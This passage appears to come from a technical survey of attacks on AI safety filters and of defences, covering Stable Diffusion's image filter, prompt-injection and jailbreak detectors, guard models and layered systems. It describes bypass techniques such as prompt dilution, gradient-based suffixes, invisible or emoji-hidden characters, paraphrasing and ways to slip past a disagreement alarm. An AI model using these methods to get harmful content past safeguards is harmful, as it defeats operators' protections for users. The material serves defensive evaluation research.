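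An attacker can compute every score and its gradient from the vectors, thresholds and encoder, without the texts. Publishing these three components therefore gave attackers white-box access and let them test attacks privately as often as they liked. Access to this filter can also help against others. *SC-Pro* (2025), for instance, built prompts with full access to it and then tried them on other image generators and safety checkers. However, anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can delete the filter, so attacks on it matter mostly when a company runs the model for other people.

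The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect and that they had hidden the texts to spare users explicit language. The researchers considered this a valid reason but still favoured openness. Hiding the texts gave little protection, since a word list was enough to recover them, but it kept companies that built on the model from noticing that the filter ignored violence.

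### Failures that needed no gradients

Rando and colleagues also got sexual pictures past the filter by adding unrelated detail to the prompt, a technique they call prompt dilution. One such prompt evaded the filter about half the time. A single embedding represents the whole scene, so every extra object moves it away from the forbidden concept. Suppose a picture's embedding is the sum of n equally strong, mutually orthogonal parts, only one of which is forbidden. Its similarity to the forbidden concept is then 1/√n of what it would be if the picture showed nothing else. Adding three unrelated details (n = 4) halves the similarity.

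The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

### Gradient-based tests of the filter

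Low similarities between pictures and texts make a threshold easier to cross. In one recent test, pictures from an unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CLIP similarity of 0.34 to the descriptions they were meant to match. Filters that compare pictures with texts therefore need low thresholds, and rotating a picture's embedding by only 2.9 degrees can lower its similarity to a text from 0.25 to 0.20.

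*MMA-Diffusion* (2024) attacked both the prompt and the picture, using the safety filter's internal scores and thresholds for the picture attack. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) altered only the input picture and tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its built-in filter. Although the attack was not optimized to evade the filter, 12% of attempts at sexual content and 42% of attempts at disturbing content succeeded. This gap is consistent with a filter that checks only for sexual concepts. Six people judged whether the resulting pictures contained such content, so some failures may have been harmless pictures rather than blocked ones.

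*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 2022 model behind three checkers: the Stable Diffusion filter, a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, and NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts in each region of a picture. The attack slightly changes a harmless input picture so that the generator produces something close to a chosen target. The researchers computed gradients on public CLIP encoders, never on the checkers. They did use the list of concepts that the 2022 study had recovered, and in some versions the search also moved the picture's embedding away from those concepts. They could also resubmit the picture with small random changes until a result passed.

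The table shows the share of 200 explicit target images for which a generated picture passed. The third row shows an earlier attack that only matches the target. The researchers added the same kind of repeated queries to it.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion filter | ViT classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the target | 4.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Match the target and avoid the concepts | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
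| Match the target, then query | 54.5% | 4.0% | 23.5% |
| Match the target and avoid the concepts, then query | 80.0% | 18.5% | 43.5% |

Most of the success came from the queries, which use no gradients. Avoiding the concepts hardly helped on its own, but it added about 25 percentage points to the success rate against the Stable Diffusion filter when the attacker could also query. Some of the benefit of querying may be luck, because each query produces a new picture. If every picture had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass 88% of the time, even if the attack never improved. Shi and colleagues don't report testing this by resubmitting the same input unchanged.

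Attacks that targeted a written description did better. Of 100 such targets, 43 passed the Stable Diffusion filter with matching alone, 63 when the search also avoided the concepts, and all 100 with queries. The first 43 needed no evasion, so the concept-avoiding search got at least 20 of the 57 blocked cases past the filter, a bypass rate of about 35%. The descriptions came from a collection that isn't limited to nudity, so the filter may never have been meant to block some of these pictures.

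A picture can also pass the filter because the attack failed to produce the forbidden content. With another generator, Kandinsky 2.2, all 100 text-target pictures passed the Stable Diffusion filter, but only 51 were similar enough to their targets to count as successes. Shi and colleagues measured this similarity with CLIP, so the count depends on the same kind of embedding that the filter uses.

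Simply rewording a prompt may be nearly as effective as an optimised attack. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) compared the two across several checkers. The best optimised attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, and the best simple rewording, which requires no access to a model, succeeded 71.5%.

### From pairs to sets

Newer filters work differently from the Stable Diffusion filter. *DiffGuard* (2024) checks the text of the prompt instead of the picture. NudeNet examines regions of the picture separately, which should make it harder to hide forbidden content in a larger scene. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still compares embeddings, but it compares each prompt with sets of harmful and harmless examples instead of one concept at a time.

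Their method starts with the prompt's CLIP embedding and passes it through a small network trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then finds the 11 nearest harmful and 11 nearest harmless examples, combines the similarities within each set, and uses a second small network to turn the two results into a score. A simplified version with three neighbours per set, which only compares averages, shows why this can help:

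| Prompt | Nearest harmful examples | Nearest harmless examples | Block if any harmful match exceeds 0.55 | Block if the harmful average is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but shares a word with one harmful example | 0.60, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Harmful, but reworded | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.28 | Allowed | Blocked |

The pairwise rule misclassifies both prompts, which the set rule classifies correctly. Li and colleagues' text filter, described in the first section, also compares an input with its nearest safe and unsafe neighbours.

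When the score indicates harm, the system still generates the picture but blurs the regions that contribute most to its similarity to the harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that this deprives attackers of the clear yes or no they need to probe a filter. But the blur is visible, so an attacker could probably still learn something from it.

On four collections of adversarial prompts, the original filter removed 71% to 75% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, and the new system removed 97% to 99.7%. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from comparing sets. In a separate test that blocked flagged prompts instead of blurring pictures, the set comparison removed only 74.5%, close to the original filter's 71.2% on the same collection. But the paper reports that the comparison flagged at least 98% of those prompts, so blocking them should have removed nearly all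 the detected body parts. The paper gives the complete system's result on that collection as 99.5% in one table and 92.8% in another.

The prompts came from existing collections, and nobody had optimised them against the new score. An attacker with full access could still compute the score's gradient, but would have to move a prompt away from a whole group of harmful examples and towards harmless ones. This may be harder than evading a single concept, but the experiments didn't measure the difference. The paper also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the system flags.

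### Detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks

Text filters in commercial use are less open. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors, most of them small fine-tuned encoders of the kind described in the first section. Five were downloadable, and the sixth, Azure Prompt Shield, ran on Microsoft's servers and returned only a label. Nvidia's NeMo Guard is the closest to a simple embedding filter, because it uses a set of decision trees to classify embeddings from a ready-made encoder.

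The researchers used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Character attacks changed the text by fixed rules, such as inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with lookalikes, without using gradients or feedback from the detector. Word attacks ranked words by their influence on the detector's decision, then replaced or misspelled the most important ones and used the detector's responses to refine the result. Each figure for altered prompts below is an average over 12 character attacks or 8 word attacks.

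| Detector | Prompts | Missed before any attack | Missed after character changes | Missed after word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Jailbreaks | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Injections | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | Jailbreaks | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v1 | Injections | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | Injections | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Jailbreaks | 0% | 73% | 13% |
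| Meta Prompt Guard | Injections | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | Jailbreaks | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| Vijil | Injections | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | Jailbreaks | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The last two columns include prompts that the detector would have missed without any changes, so they overstate the bypass rate. With word changes, 13% of jailbreaks got past Azure, but 10% passed without them. The changes therefore needed to work on only about 3% of the blocked jailbreaks to produce this result. For prompt injections against Azure, the same calculation gives about 37% for word changes and 52% for character changes. These two estimates are rougher because the published detection rates for unaltered injections are consistent with a set of 650 prompts, not the 476 used in the attacks.

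The two classes of attack exploited different weaknesses. Meta's detector withstood word changes to injections but missed 70% of injections with altered characters, while Protect AI v2 showed the opposite pattern. The most effective character attack, which hides text inside emoji, got past the detectors every time. The detector may never receive readable text from which to compute a useful embedding, so this attack's success has little to do with distances between meanings. Hackett and colleagues argue that the chatbot behind the detector can often still read such text. They checked whether altered prompts kept their function but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement, so the table shows how often prompts passed the detector, not how often they succeeded against a chatbot.

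None of these figures isolates the effect of gradients. The paper lists gradients as one of several ways to rank words, alongside removing a word and seeing how the score changes, but it doesn't report separate results for each method. It also calls a detector that returns confidence scores "white-box", although a gradient attack requires more access than that.

### What a label conceals

If Azure Prompt Shield allows an altered prompt, an outside tester can't tell why from the returned label. The tokenizer may have discarded unusual characters, the encoder may have moved the prompt towards harmless text, or the original prompt may have been so close to the threshold that almost any edit would have worked. Each cause requires a different fix.

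Results like these also go out of date. Protect AI released the two versions of its detector in November 2023 and April 2024. The share of injections missed after character changes fell from 77% to 20% between versions, partly because the second detected far more unaltered injections. Microsoft can update its detector without releasing a new file for others to compare with the old one.

Hackett and colleagues informed the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025. All the vendors agreed to publication, but the paper doesn't report whether any of them changed their products in response. Most of the researchers work for Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, so an independent retest would be valuable. Legal restrictions make such tests harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) left out commercial services because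 their terms restrict adversarial testing.

### Why attacks transfer, and why they often fail to

An attacker who can't compute a closed filter's gradient can use the gradient of a substitute. Suppose the attacker makes a small change of length ε in the direction that lowers the substitute's score g₁ fastest. The real filter's score g₂ then changes by about

−ε · |∇g₂| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 0.8, the change works 80% as well as one computed on the real filter. If the gradients are as unrelated as two random directions in 768 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 0.04 in size, and the change does no more than random noise.

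Two filters that share an encoder have more similar gradients, because they compute the same embedding and differ only in their heads. If the developers also trained the heads on similar data, the heads' weights will probably point in similar directions. Shared training data can help an attacker even when the encoders differ, because both filters may rely on the same accidental cues, or neither may have been trained on a certain kind of text.

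Attacks developed on a substitute model with a different encoder may not transfer to the real filter. Different encoders split text differently and react to different details. A search that tests thousands of candidates also tends to select those that exploit quirks of the substitute, which the real filter may not share. Even when the gradients are similar, the real filter may block the original input by a wider margin, so the same change isn't large enough. Attackers can partly compensate by continuing to lower the substitute's score after it crosses the threshold.

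This explanation fits most of the earlier failures, including the failures of Leong's suffixes, the altered photographs in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, and Gupta and colleagues' meaningless queries. Liang and colleagues' suffixes, which only had to push texts in a broad direction, transferred better.

The results in *Mirage* suggest that avoiding a list of common concepts also works against a fairly broad range of checkers. With written targets, it raised the share of pictures that passed by 20 percentage points for both the Stable Diffusion filter and the ViT classifier, and by 25 for NudeNet. The gain was no larger for the Stable Diffusion filter, the only one of the three that compares CLIP embeddings, so using a substitute model from the same family gave the attacker no clear advantage. With explicit images as targets, the gain was 3 points or less for every checker, possibly because those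 pictures were further from the thresholds.

Hackett and colleagues tested a more limited kind of transfer, using Protect AI v2's confidence scores to choose which words to change and then trying the changes on Azure Prompt Shield. Averaged over the eight word attacks, the share of injections that passed rose from about 64% to 70%. For jailbreaks it rose from 13% to 14.6%, or about one more prompt out of 78. The paper reports a largest improvement of 33% for jailbreaks, which amounts to three prompts. Because the attacker still had to query Azure to test the replacements, the experiment shows that a substitute model can guide an attack but doesn't show that a finished attack would transfer.

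### Prompts that the classifiers hadn't seen

Young tested ten open guard models, which are language models rather than embedding filters, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a business or research setting, and none were optimised, with gradients or otherwise. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of those correctly but 33.8% of the new ones.

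Accuracy combines two things, blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones, and the two sets had very different mixtures. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A guard that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The published totals make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught:

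| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did get worse, by far more than the margin of error of about 8 points. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains most or all of the drop. Young's conclusion that every model did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

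The cause of the real declines is uncertain. Young suspects that the guards were trained on the public prompts but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts also hid their intent more carefully, so a fair test of memorisation would need new prompts in the old style. Some of the labels are debatable. One published example of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want to allow. Accuracy can also depend on how a guard's instructions are worded. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% across seven templates.

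An operator who had tested Qwen3Guard only on the public prompts would have expected it to miss about one harmful prompt in ten. It missed about two in three of the new prompts, which were written in ordinary language without any other tools.

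## Trials of defences

The suffixes that Leong built against one safety classifier failed on another. An operator can use this as a defence by running two classifiers on every input and treating a large difference between their scores as a sign of attack. Other defences try to make a single classifier harder to fool, or place several filters in a row. Each adds delay, false positives or both.

### An alarm for disagreement

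Let f_A be the score from the classifier that makes the decision and f_B the score from its partner. The alarm goes off if the gap between f_A and f_B exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit so that the gap stayed below it for 95% of clean inputs, which means about one clean input in 20 would cause a false alarm.

The test used the 49 prompts that scored below 0.5 on the DeBERTa classifier after the GCG attack. With Llama Guard 3 as the partner, the alarm caught 37 of them. When Leong replaced the optimised suffixes with 20 random tokens, the alarm went off for only 6 of the 49. The average gap was 0.78 with GCG suffixes and 0.21 with random ones, so the alarm doesn't react to gibberish alone. A random suffix probably leaves both scores high in most cases, so the first classifier blocks the prompt anyway.

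The partner's score stays high because GCG keeps replacements based only on whether they reduce DeBERTa's score. The harmful request remains in the prompt, so a partner with different parameters can still detect it.

The best partner was Text-Moderation, which caught 46 of the 49. It has the same DeBERTa-v3-base architecture as the target, so different training was evidently enough to make it a good partner. Leong tested only four classifiers, so architecture may still matter, especially against an attacker who targets both models.

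An alarm that used both Text-Moderation and Llama Guard caught 48 prompts, and adding ShieldGemma didn't increase that number. But if two partner classifiers each give false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, the combined alarm gives them on 5% to 10%. Leong didn't tighten the individual limits to compensate.

A large language model can also serve as the partner. Leong tested this with a simpler rule, which raises the alarm if the language model scores a prompt at 0.5 or more and DeBERTa scores it lower. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, caught 41 of the 49 prompts, with 7 false alarms on 1,000 harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught 46, with 6 false alarms, at about nine times the price. When the prompts were in Spanish, GPT-4o-mini caught only 31. In a separate timing test, a GPT-4.1 partner typically took 1.2 seconds to answer, about 100 times as long as the small filters described in the first section.

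Language models can also fail without a visible error. Reasoning models write hidden intermediate text before they answer, and a limit on output length can cut them off before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no score for any of 100 prompts. If the software treats a missing score as safe, it flags none of them. Testing with simple harmless prompts might not reveal the problem, because o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to answer half of those and 117 to answer half of the harmful prompts with suffixes.

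Leong tested a monitor that looks for unusual patterns in a single classifier's scores by comparing the latest scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. It missed successful GCG attacks on DeBERTa in 38 of 40 trials, because those prompts scored about 0.01, just like harmless traffic. A monitor on Llama Guard's scores detected the same prompts in 14 of 40 trials.

### Attacking both classifiers

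An attacker who has the parameters of both classifiers can try to lower both scores at once. Leong tested this on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, saved at different points in the same training run. The search minimised the average of the two models' losses. Both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

Seven of the 20 prompts, including 5 of the 11 apparent successes, already scored below 0.5 on the target and needed no attack. Of the 13 prompts that both models originally blocked, the attack got 6 (46%) past both. Suffixes aimed at one model rarely worked on others from the same training run. Of 28 cases where the other model had originally blocked the prompt, only 2 ended below 0.5.

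The real limit may be worse for the defender than 46%, because the search used the wrong token vectors to calculate part of the second model's gradient, and a corrected search might do better. But the two models were closely related. Attacking DeBERTa and Llama Guard together could be harder, because they split text into different tokens, but Leong didn't test this.

### Why the search can stall

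Another attacker might try to lower the target's score while keeping the two scores close, so that the alarm stays silent. Leong's version minimises

L = f_A + λ (f_B − f_A)²

where λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises disagreement. Suppose the partner's score f_B doesn't move, and call the gap g = f_B − f_A. If the attacker lowers f_A by a small amount h, the first term falls by h. The gap grows to g + h, so the second term rises from λg² to λ(g + h)², which is an increase of about 2λgh. The total change is therefore

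ΔL ≈ −h + 2λgh = −h (1 − 2λg)

Lowering f_A helps only while 2λg is less than 1. The search stalls at a gap of

g = 1/(2λ)

and beyond that point it would raise the target's score again. Leong used λ = 2, which gives a gap of 0.25. If the partner's score is 1, the target's score stalls at 0.75 and the classifier still blocks the prompt.

| Pair of models | Prompts | Still blocked | Gap in blocked cases |
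|---|---|---|---|
| Saved after epochs 1 and 5 | 20 | 14 (70%) | Median 0.250 |
| Saved after epochs 3 and 10 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 0.242 to 0.250 |

The formula predicted where the search would stall, but the share of prompts that reached that point differed greatly between the pairs. In two cases the attack made a prompt easier to catch, raising the target's score from just below 0.5 to about 0.75. Leong could not identify why the second pair did worse, and with only 10 prompts, some of the difference may be due to chance.

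The stall comes from the attacker's choice of formula, so an operator shouldn't count on it. With λ = 0.5, the predicted gap is 1, and the penalty no longer keeps the target's score from falling to zero. In another test, the share of prompts still blocked fell from 60% at λ = 8 to 25% at λ = 0.5.

But a smaller penalty doesn't stop the alarm from going off. If the partner's score stays at 1, any input that the target scores below 0.5 leaves a gap of more than 0.5, so an alarm with a limit below 0.5 will go off whatever λ is. The attacker has to find edits that lower the partner's score as well. An attacker who knows the alarm's limit could let the gap grow to just below it instead of penalising every small difference.

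### Cleaning up the token vectors

A disagreement alarm does not make the first classifier harder to fool. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the classifiers Llama Guard 2 and 3 by adding a small module that removes the effect of an attack.

They first compared how the guard processed ordinary and altered texts. The vectors already differed at the first layer, but the estimated probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" stayed similar until layer 27 of 32, then separated quickly. This suggested making the correction early. After the guard looks up the token vectors x, the module changes them to

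x̃ = x + γΔ(x)

Δ is a small neural network that compresses each vector from 4,096 numbers to 512 and expands it again. The factor γ starts at or near zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. Training on 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples then adjusts γ and Δ while the guard's own parameters stay fixed. Other parts of the module adjust which tokens the guard attends to and smooth the vectors in the early layers.

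The table shows accuracy on 100 examples per condition.

| Guard and benchmark | GCG, original guard | GCG, with module | Unaltered texts, with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 18% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 12% | 90% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, AdvBench | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 28% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, XSTest | 18% | 93% | 94% |
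| Llama Guard 2, AdvBench | 6% | 70% | 94% |

The module also did well against eleven other attacks and added only about 2% to the guard's running time. The paper's summary gives an increase from at most 5% to about 95%, which overstates some of the results. On AdvBench, the original Llama Guard 3 averaged 22% across the twelve attacks, and Llama Guard 2 with the module averaged 78%.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary texts is hard to interpret. Both original guards scored 100% on the unaltered texts of all three benchmarks, which suggests their own answers served as the correct labels. If so, the module changed 6% to 8% of the guards' decisions, and some of those changes may have been improvements. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish harmless texts the guard now blocks from harmful ones it now allows, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to well above 8%.

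It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing noise. A network placed directly after the token table processes each token separately, so it gives a token the same new vector wherever it appears, which amounts to editing the table. The network can weaken tokens that often appear in attacks, but it treats a token in an attack suffix the same way as that token in an ordinary sentence. Any correction that depends on context has to come from the parts of the module deeper in the model.

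The published training formula rewards the modified guard for matching the original guard's answers, but those answers are mostly wrong on attacked texts. The formula makes sense only if the target is the original guard's answer to the text before the attack.

Like renormalisation, the module doesn't block gradients. A researcher would have to rerun the search with the module in place to measure how well it resists an adaptive attack.

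### Adversarial training and robust encoders

Lv and colleagues trained their module on a fixed collection of attacks. Full adversarial training generates new attacks as the classifier changes. It chooses the parameters θ to

minimise over θ: average over inputs x of [ max over permitted x′ of loss(θ, x′) ]

In each round, the developer attacks the current classifier, then trains it to classify the results correctly.

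For a classifier with a linear head, the score is z = w · x + b, and a shift of length ε in the embedding can lower z by at most ε|w|. If w is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a shift of 0.1 can lower the score by up to 0.5. Adversarial training therefore pushes the scores of harmful texts to at least 0.5 above the threshold and those of harmless texts to at least 0.5 below it. If the two classes are too close together for that, the classifier either misclassifies some ordinary texts or remains vulnerable on some attacked ones. Doubling w doesn't help, because it doubles the possible drop as well as the gap between the classes' scores.

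Training on attacked prompts adds no delay once the filter is in use, but the training itself is slow. If each text attack took a minute, attacking all 26,000 prompts in Reflex-Guard's training set once would take 18 days on one machine, and the developer would have to repeat it as the classifier changed. Training on attacked token vectors is faster, but Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it gave less protection than training on real altered texts.

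Training mostly protects a classifier against the kinds of attack included in the training data. Leong's DeBERTa classifier was trained on prompts like the jailbreak templates and almost always blocked them, but it remained vulnerable to GCG. Lv and colleagues trained on suffixes, rewritten texts and word substitutions, the same broad types of attack that they tested. Their results are encouraging for defence against those types but give little information about new ones.

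A developer can also apply adversarial training to the encoder alone. The training then looks for the permitted edit that moves an embedding furthest and adjusts the encoder to bring the edited text back towards the original embedding. Its loss is

max over permitted x′ of |E_new(x′) − E_old(x)|²

where E_old is the original encoder and E_new the one in training. This needs no labels for harm. If it works, every head that uses the encoder can benefit, and existing heads may need little retraining because unaltered texts keep nearly the same embeddings.

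The angles reported earlier show how robust the encoder would have to be. For the text that was 5.1 degrees from the boundary, the filter is safe if no permitted edit turns the embedding by more than that. Failing to find such an edit during training doesn't guarantee that none exists, since a stronger search might find one.

The developer also has to decide which edits to permit. If the list includes a change that reverses the meaning, the training teaches the encoder to ignore that reversal. Chen and colleagues' antonym tests showed that even a list of good synonyms can have this effect. A robust encoder for a safety filter would need a similar test, with pairs in which a small edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one.

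### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't retrain the encoder. It makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and follows the majority. Suppose the noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to each entry of the embedding, and the classifier blocks a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The majority decision then stays the same for every embedding within a distance of

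R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and p is 0.84, R is about 0.1. This guarantee is called a certificate. It holds for any kind of head, including decision trees, because the calculation uses only the share of blocked copies.

The operator has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the classifier blocks all 100 sampled copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If it blocks all of 1,000 copies, the radius grows to only 2.5σ. Adding more noise can also increase the radius, but it hides information the classifier needs.

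For a linear head, the radius R that smoothing certifies is the embedding's original distance d from the boundary, which the operator could calculate directly. The noise crosses the boundary only when its component along w is more than d. The share of blocked copies is then p = Φ(d/σ), so R = σ × d/σ = d.

A certificate for embeddings, like formal verification of a classifier head, doesn't show which edits to the text are safe. Leong removed a smoothing analysis from a later version of the paper because it assumed normally distributed noise and nobody had checked that assumption for an attack that replaces tokens.

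The operator can get a certificate for text by randomising the text instead. Suppose the filter classifies random selections of 4 tokens from a 20-token prompt. If an attacker replaces two tokens, 37% of the possible selections contain a replaced token, so a filter that originally blocked at least 87% of the selections must still block a majority. With three replacements, 51% of the selections could change, so the method can't guarantee anything. The protection is small, and the classifier has to recognise harm from only a fifth of the prompt.

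This certificate covers replaced tokens but not an added suffix. Erase-and-check covers suffixes and doesn't use random noise. It runs the classifier on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the prompt is guaranteed to be blocked, but only if the classifier flags the request alone. The method takes 21 runs of the classifier per prompt. If each run had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the total false positive rate would be about 19%. The real rate would probably be lower because the shortened texts are so similar.

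### Several filters in a row

Operators can also combine filters that look for different things. A gibberish detector can stop meaningless strings before they reach an embedding filter, and reranking can correct a retriever's mistakes afterwards. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system for detecting jailbreaks.

The first stage compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and considers the three most similar ones. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of attack methods taken from 30 research papers. Prompts that pass both stages go to the chatbot, and a final stage compares its answer with about 900 stored harmful answers. When the final stage flags an answer, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the first stage's collection.

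On 1,440 jailbreak prompts for ChatGLM3-6B, an older chatbot chosen for its weak safety training, the first two stages caught 93.1%, and the final stage raised this only to 93.9%. When Chang and colleagues looked only at prompts that had produced harmful answers, the first two stages missed 13.7%, and the final stage caught only 15.9% of those misses, so 11.5% of the harmful prompts got through. If the final stage had caught 90% of the misses, about 1% would have got through. An added layer helps much less if it fails on the same inputs as earlier layers or is weak in general.

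The researchers then attacked the similarity stage by having GPT-4o-mini replace words in each prompt with synonyms. The model made up to 20 rounds of changes, stopping when the prompt's similarity to the stored jailbreaks fell below the threshold.

| Result | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the similarity stage | Not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
| Passed both input stages | 6.9% | 48 (3.3%) |
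| Produced the harmful answer | 4.9% | 20 (1.4%) |

Paraphrasing got more prompts past the similarity stage but made the full attack less successful. Chang and colleagues suggest that reducing the similarity may also have removed features that made the prompts work. Stored jailbreaks resemble each other partly because they share instructions and role-play scenarios that get chatbots to comply, and a prompt that no longer resembles them may have lost these. Similarly, an attacker who makes a request less similar to forbidden examples may remove the details that make it harmful.

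The figures are consistent with this explanation. About 71% of the original prompts that passed both input stages produced a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the paraphrased ones. The two groups contain different prompts, though, so part of the difference may come from which prompts passed.

Paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 4.9% to 1.4%, but an attacker could try the original prompt first and paraphrase it only if it failed. If the system responded the same way each time, at least 4.9% of the prompts would still succeed, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the system was safer. The paraphrasing also targeted only the similarity stage. An attacker who could test a prompt against the whole system would keep only changes that helped with every stage and still produced the harmful answer.

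The system blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In one case, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored "jailbreak" that also asked for a travel itinerary. The stored prompt seems to have been harmless, so some false positives come from mistakes in the collection. ChatGPT wrote the test prompts, and the false positive rate might be higher for real questions about security or medicine.

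The system is also slow. The input stages take 6.8 seconds on average, and checking the answer takes another 3.6. Most of that time is spent waiting for an outside language model. A company could use a faster filter first and send only uncertain cases to a system like this, but then a prompt that the fast filter confidently allows would never reach the slower one.

### How to read a failed attack

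A weak test can make a defence look strong. One example is the detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026). It reads token vectors from Mamba-130M, a small language model, one at a time and updates an internal state after each. It then averages the results and blocks the prompt if the final score is above 0.

Thapliyal used gradients to change the token vectors of 20 harmful prompts. After 100 steps, the detector's average score had fallen only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt had crossed the threshold. Thapliyal attributes this to the large margin and to the way the detector combines information over many tokens. But the fall is less than 0.2% of the margin, so it could also mean that the search barely tested the detector.

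Two attacks that replaced actual tokens gave a very different result. Each ran for ten steps on 30 direct requests.

| Attack | Direct requests that got through | Requests in jailbreak templates that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on token vectors | 0% | Not reported |
| Token replacement, scores only | 93% | 0% |
| Token replacement, with gradients | 100% | 0% |

The tiny movement in the first test therefore didn't show that the detector was robust. The paper's proofs don't show it either, because they apply to a separate, simplified linear model. That model's certificates cover changes of 0.0001 in each entry of the token vectors, which is less than the average effect of a typing error.

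Several checks could have revealed the problem before anyone replaced a token. The simplest is to increase the attacker's limit. Thapliyal let the vectors of the whole prompt move by a total distance of 0.5, or about 0.11 per token in a 20-token prompt if the change is spread evenly. If replacing one token moves its vector much further than that, the test covers only changes far smaller than a real edit. A researcher can measure the usual distance between token vectors and base the limit on it.

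An attack with no limit on how much it can change the prompt should always succeed, because the attacker could turn the prompt into an ordinary harmless one. If it fails, the search is faulty. Success should also rise as the attacker gets more freedom. In a small test by Leong, GCG succeeded on seven of ten prompts with 10-token suffixes, eight with 20 tokens and nine with 40, as expected of a working attack.

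The researcher should also compare the change in score that the gradient predicts with the actual change. If a total movement of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.006, reaching the threshold at that rate would take a movement of about 300. Yet ten token replacements were enough for every direct request. If those requests started with similar scores, each replacement lowered the score by at least 0.37 on average. Either the token vectors are extremely far apart, the score falls faster further from the starting point, or the search didn't follow the gradient properly. Measuring the effect of one very small step would help to separate these explanations.

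A search can also stop too early or get stuck. Running it for longer and from several starting points shows whether the success rate has levelled off. When Leong ran the attack on both classifiers for 200 steps instead of 50, the same 3 of 10 prompts remained blocked, so more steps alone probably wouldn't help, though a different starting point or objective might.

A gradient attack should do better than random changes of the same size, and usually at least as well as a search that can make the same edits but uses only the classifier's scores. If it doesn't, the gradient may be nearly zero or misleading. Researchers can also run the same attack on a classifier known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

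A test should include every part of the defence and use the threshold the operator would choose. At its default threshold of 0, Thapliyal's detector blocked 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Raising the threshold to 2.46 reduced this to 1.0% while still catching 99% of harmful prompts, so an operator would probably prefer the higher threshold. But this would reduce the average margin from 3.7 to about 1.2, so an attack could evade the detector with a much smaller change in score.

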